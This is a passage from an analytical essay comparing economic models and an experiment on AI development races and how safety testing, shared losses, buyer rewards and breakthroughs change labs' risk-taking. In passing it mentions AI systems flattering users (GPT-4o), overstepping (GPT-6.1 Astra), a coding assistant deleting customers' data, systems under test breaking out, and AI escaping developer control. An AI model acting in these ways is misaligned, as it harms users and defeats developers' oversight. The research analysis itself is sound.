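The laboratories in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard of disaster that may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold.

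The firms can race at top speed or *pace*, which means keeping level with the threshold. Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year, a rival's racing lowers it by 10 percent, and the threshold advances at half the top speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

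If the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and only racing is an equilibrium. Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between 5 and 10 percent, both are equilibria. At a hazard rate of 7 percent and an interest rate of 15 percent, for example, each firm expects discounted profits of 10 times its current annual profit if both pace, but 8.3 times if both race. They may still race, because a firm that slows down can't make its rival slow down too.

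Pacing can also begin when one firm is ahead. The leader pauses or moves with the threshold while its rival catches up, and then they pace together. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold in the example advanced at 80 percent of top speed, racing would stop being an equilibrium once the hazard rate exceeded 4 percent, instead of 10 percent.

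A greater danger therefore makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Tan's it has no effect on when they deploy. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can remove the danger by letting the threshold catch up, and can respond when a rival slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm hide new capabilities for a fixed delay before deploying them. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival notices and responds, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. In the example with a 7 percent hazard, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is less than about 4.7 years. At 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. Above 10 percent, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is, because neither firm would want to race even if it could do so in secret.

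Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from letting outside evaluators report on unreleased models. However, the firms in their model can't advance the safety threshold themselves. A developer that moved staff from safety research to capability research would slow the threshold's advance as well as speed up the frontier's, so a real race could be more dangerous than the one they describe.

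### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

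Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a player's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The payoffs may help explain the first result. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once would win the game and raise the player's expected total to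 103 points with a maximum risk of 60 percent, or 99 with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a longer lead was instead estimated to slightly increase Unsafe play.

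Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made them less careful than they would have been alone. It also can't show how people act when their haste endangers somebody else.

### How safety pays in these models

In the markets described earlier, careful work sometimes increased a firm's sales or saved it rework, and sometimes mattered less because the firm could fix faults later. The table shows which of these possibilities the models and the experiment include.

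| | Buyers reward safety | Safety work speeds development | Danger can fall after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No, the reward is for being first | No, it delays arrival | No, doom is final |
| Gan | No, sales don't count | No, it uses computing that research could use | Partly, as safety knowledge grows |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No, profit depends on capability | No, the firms do no safety work | Partly, as the threshold catches up |
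| The experiment | No, Safe pays less each round | No, Safe is slower | No |

The two models marked "partly" come closer to including repair than that label may suggest. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard from both existing and later AI models by almost two-thirds. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a system that is dangerous today becomes harmless once the threshold passes it. But no firm in either model can choose to fix its own product sooner. Firms also can't learn from small failures, because the only failure in either model is a disaster that ends everyone's profits.

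These assumptions suit a danger that buyers can't see and nobody can undo, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control. They poorly fit faults that customers care about, such as GPT-4o's flattery or GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping, because a firm in these race models never loses a customer over a bad release.

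## Five ways to write safety into a race model

A small invented model can show how much a race model's assumptions about safety matter, because we can change one assumption and keep everything else the same. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not based on any real developer.

Two labs each choose how many months to test a new system before releasing it. If they test for equally long, each has an even chance of winning a prize of 1. Each month that a lab tests less than its rival adds 5 percentage points to its chance, and each extra month subtracts 5. Only the winner's system can do damage. After t months of testing, it fails with probability

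f = 0.6e^(−0.2t).

The chance of failure is 60 percent with no testing, 33 percent after three months and 18 percent after six. A failure causes a loss of 1, equal to the value of the prize. There is no interest, so delay harms a lab only by letting rivals get ahead.

The labs are identical, so the relevant equilibrium is one in which both test for the same length of time and neither would gain by changing. Testing lowers the failure probability of a lab's own system at a rate of 0.2f per month. The lab wins half the time, so an extra month is worth 0.1f to it. The five encodings differ mainly in what the lab gives up for that 0.1f.

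### The winner pays for its own failure

Suppose that only the winner bears the loss. A month of testing costs a lab 5 points of its chance to win. Winning is worth 1 − f on average, because the winner also takes on the risk of failure. The labs therefore test until

0.1f = 0.05(1 − f),

which gives f = 1/3. Both test for 2.9 months, and the winner's system fails with a probability of 33 percent.

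This is how losses usually work in ordinary product markets, where a firm bears the losses from its own faulty products. Samsung, for example, bore most of the cost of its faulty Note 7 phones. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier AI race model, developers that ignore safety procedures move faster and avoid the cost of following them, but each runs its own risk of disaster. A developer that follows the procedures half the time runs half the risk of one that never follows them.

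Justifying this encoding for AI would require evidence that victims can trace a failure to one developer, that the developer can pay, and that its rivals carry on unharmed. These conditions seem plausible when a coding assistant deletes customers' data, but not when a disaster costs more than the developer owns.

### Both labs bear the loss

Now suppose that each lab loses 1 if there is a failure, whoever wins. The labs cut testing to 0.9 months, and the probability of failure rises to 50 percent, even though the same failure now does twice as much damage to the labs.

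This happens because losing the race no longer protects a lab. When only the winner bears the harm from a failure, the loser misses the prize but escapes the risk. When both bear it, the loser is exposed to its rival's system, which in equilibrium is as likely to fail as its own. A lab that gives up 5 percentage points of its chance to win therefore loses the full 0.05, and it stops testing when 0.1f = 0.05. Each lab's expected payoff falls from 0.33 to zero.

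How long the labs test depends on how the loser fares after a failure. If customers switched to the loser and it gained 1, the labs would test for 4.4 months and the risk would be 25 percent. Each lab would have less reason to hurry, because it would profit if its rival won and then failed.

In Tan's preemption race, the shared loss cancels completely out of the decision to deploy, but it cancels only partly in the model here, because a lab can make its own system safer by testing. Doubling the loss from failure from 1 to 2 halves the probability of failure from 50 to 25 percent, so each lab's expected loss stays at 0.5.

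In product markets, one firm's failure can hurt every seller by leading regulators to close the market or by frightening buyers away. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's early race model treats an AI disaster similarly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model so that the winner's level of safety alone decides whether there is a disaster, and the losers' payoffs also depend on avoiding one. Evidence for this encoding would come from how an incident at one developer affects other developers' sales and the rules they face. If the winner lost control of a very capable system, it is hard to see how the losing labs could escape the damage.

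### Testing that pays, saves time or does harm

The other three encodings keep the shared loss and change what a month of testing does.

**Buyers reward testing.** Each month of testing earns a lab 0.025 in extra sales, whether or not it wins. That covers half the cost of delay, so the labs test until 0.1f = 0.025. They test for 4.4 months, with a risk of 25 percent. (The extra sales have to stop growing at some point, here after a year of testing, or a lab could give up the race and profit from testing forever.)

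The mechanism is the same as in Cohen and colleagues' launch model, where further work wins buyers. Applying it to AI would require evidence that customers pay more for a system because its developer tested it longer for severe harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as spreading slowly in safety-critical areas, as we would expect if buyers there wait for reassurance. Regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could also slow its spread, so a better test would compare sales of similar systems with different safety records.

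**Testing saves rework.** The first three months of testing cause no delay, because they prevent repairs that would have taken just as long. A fourth month would lose a lab 0.05 and gain it only 0.033, so the labs stop after three months, with a risk of 33 percent.

This is how better methods made some software projects both faster and more reliable. A developer could check whether it applies to AI by recording how long faults take to fix when found early in training and when found late. The records would have to cover faults that could lead to a catastrophe, since time saved on ordinary bugs is weak evidence about those.

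**Testing does harm.** Each month of one lab's testing adds an expected loss of 0.02 for each lab, because a system under test can break out or misbehave, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. A lab now loses 0.07 from a month of its own testing and gains at most 0.06, so neither lab tests and the risk is 60 percent.

The closest published equivalent is in Gan's model, where slower development leaves dangerous systems in use for longer. If laboratories learned nothing about safety in the meantime, a month of delay would only add danger, and even a rule shared by all of them would not slow them down. For AI, the relevant evidence would be the number and severity of incidents per month of testing, with systems isolated the way developers actually isolate them.

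Testing can be worthwhile even in the invented model, where the tests themselves do harm. A rule that made both labs test for 5.5 months would cut the probability of failure to 20 percent and leave both better off, after counting that harm. Only a rule requiring more than about 14 months would be worse for them than no testing.

### Which results survive

The table gives the probability of failure in each version, first with the original numbers and then with one change at a time. In the second column of results, a month's lead adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning instead of 5. In the third, the labs bear half the loss from a failure and outsiders bear the rest. In the fourth, an untested system has a 50 percent chance of failing instead of 60 percent. In the last, half of the original risk comes from faults that the tests can't find.

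| Encoding | Original numbers | A lead counts double | Labs bear half the loss | Systems start safer | Tests miss half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 33% | 50% | 60% | 33% | 53% |
| Both labs pay | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Buyers reward testing | 25% | 60% | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| Testing saves rework | 33% | 33% | 33% | 27% | 46% |
| Testing does harm | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

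Sharing the loss never makes the labs safer than making the winner bear it all. A common rule for both labs also helps in all five versions. With the original numbers, requiring both labs to test for one more month lowers the risk by about a fifth and raises both their expected payoffs.

The effect of fiercer competition depends on how safety is written into the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. That holds in the first three rows of the table. Fiercer competition makes no difference where testing saves rework, because the labs would gain no time by skipping the first three months of testing. It also makes no difference where testing does harm, because the labs already do no testing.

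When outsiders bear half the loss, labs that would otherwise test do less testing in every version except the one where testing saves rework. In that version, they would complete the three months of testing even if they bore hardly any of the loss. Assuming that safety work saves time therefore removes most of the problem of external loss from the model.

Whether a lab benefits from holding back alone also depends on how the model represents safety. Suppose one lab can publicly bind itself to six months of testing. Its rival is then more likely to win, and so more likely to be the one whose system can fail, which gives the rival a reason to test for longer. The probability of failure falls in all five versions, for instance from 50 to 28 percent when both labs bear the loss from a failure. But the lab that binds itself gains only in that version, where its payoff rises from zero to 0.07,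 and in the version where buyers also reward testing, where it rises from 0.36 to 0.41. In the other three versions, the commitment lowers its payoff.

### A safety breakthrough that changes nothing

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Their model starts with a curve that gives the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster.

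A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Companies can also push performance further for the same risk, and competition gives them a reason to do so. This is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts, but Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the online version of the model, says it can cancel all of the safety benefit of a breakthrough in a competitive race.

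The fourth column of results in the table shows the same thing. When systems start out safer, the labs in the first three versions test less, and the final risk doesn't change. If the winner pays, for instance, testing falls from 2.9 months to 2.0. The reduction in testing exactly offsets the safer start because each month of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. With a different curve, the offset would not be exact.

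The published model has an important exception for companies already at a *performance boundary*, where any further gain in performance would be prohibitively expensive. A safety improvement lowers the risk in this case because the companies can't use it to increase performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety and have already pushed performance as far as they can. The labs in the "testing does harm" row are in a similar position, since they have already stopped testing.

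A breakthrough could even raise total risk in the model, but only if it applied at every level of performance and the contest followed a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Gan's calculations suggest that partial cancellation is more realistic. If the laboratories learned a quarter more from each month of safety research and kept the same speed, the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

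The kind of breakthrough also matters. Suppose researchers improve the tests instead of making untested systems safer, so that testing removes risk at a rate of 0.3 per month instead of 0.2. The risk then falls in all five versions. Where both labs pay, it drops from 50 to 33 percent, and testing rises from 0.9 to 2.0 months because each month removes more risk.

### Does more computing power make a race safer?

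Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the relation between safety and performance vary directly. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between the two. The odds that its system causes no disaster are

s = A·X^α·p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety work is. The key parameter is θ. If it is positive, better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If it is zero or negative, there is little or no conflict between them, as when only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

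Suppose performance, like safety, rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and a lab doubles the computing power it devotes to each. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent. If θ is 1, they stay the same, and if θ is 2, they fall by 29 percent. Jensen and colleagues accordingly find that more expensive computing makes identical labs safer if θ is above a threshold, which is 1 in this example, and more dangerous if θ is below it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that limits on computing can make a race safer or more dangerous, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms.

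Jensen and colleagues then compare a model in which every lab can cause a disaster with one in which only the winner can. The threshold for θ applies in both cases. In both, a large enough subsidy to one lab also makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and the lab can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely.

Other conclusions depend on which labs can cause a disaster. Suppose one lab thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does. Subsidising the more worried lab is better if only the winner can cause a disaster, but not always if every lab can. These results come from solving the model at many combinations of parameters, without a general proof, and the value of θ is assumed because nobody has measured it.

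The source of danger matters in the two-lab model too. If both labs release their systems, either system can fail, and each lab loses 1 whether one or both fail, then 0.9 months of testing is still an equilibrium. But the probability of at least one failure is now 75 percent instead of 50. No testing is also an equilibrium.

### The curve is a guess, and so is the measure

Nobody knows how quickly testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and the formula for f isn't based on data, but some of the results don't depend on it. When both labs pay, they stop testing once another month would lower the failure probability by less than 10 percentage points. When only the winner pays, they stop once another month would lower it by less than 10 × (1 − f) points, which is always a lower threshold. The labs therefore test at least as long when only the winner pays, as long as each month of testing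 reduces f by less than the month before.

The last column of the table shows that the ranking of three versions does depend on the curve. With the original numbers, the risk is lowest when buyers reward testing. If the tests can't find half of the risk, the risk is lower when testing saves rework or when the winner pays. A modeller who wants to rank those three needs to know how much of the risk the tests can find.

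A race model should also distinguish between kinds of safety, because the tests that please buyers may not be the ones that prevent a disaster. If the two are entirely separate, a month spent on faults customers notice earns a lab 0.025 but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The lab loses more than 0.025 by spending that month, so the labs skip this work. They spend 0.9 months on severe faults, and the risk rises from 25 percent back to 50 percent.

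When testing saves rework and the two kinds of fault are again separated, the labs spend three months on ordinary faults, which adds no delay, and then 0.9 months on severe ones. They test for 3.9 months in total, a month longer than when the winner pays, yet the risk is 50 percent instead of 33. A regulator who measured safety by the length of testing would rank the two cases in the wrong order. A model can handle this by giving each kind of safety work its own effect on speed, sales and risk.

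### Labs that race again, and states that race

The two labs in the model choose once, but real developers release one system after another and can react to what a rival did last time. Suppose the labs agree to test for six months before every release, and go back to the one-race outcome forever if either breaks the agreement. Suppose also that the series continues after a failure, and that each lab learns after each race how long the other tested. If both labs bear the loss from a failure, neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of another race is at least 14 percent. If only the winner bears it, that chance has to be at least 28 percent.

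The shared loss makes a single race more dangerous, but when the race is repeated, it also makes an agreement easier to keep, because a return to racing would hurt both labs more. Fudenberg and Koh likewise point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. But repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, because in their model racing remains an equilibrium at low levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

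States also differ from firms in that they don't need customers for their military systems, and courts can't easily make them pay for harm abroad. Models that represent safety through sales or liability therefore fit states poorly. Rules are also harder to enforce on states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is difficult across national borders. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

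A state may also suffer directly from a rival's victory. Suppose that in the model, losing the race carries a penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the prize, on top of any loss from a failure. When both sides bear the loss from a failure, this penalty ends testing altogether and raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent. When only the winner bears it, the risk rises from 33 to 40 percent. Where testing saves rework, the penalty changes nothing.

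Stafford and colleagues also find that if the competing states are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Fudenberg and Koh think their results for firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That would require each government to observe the other's progress and to value its own future gains enough to protect them.
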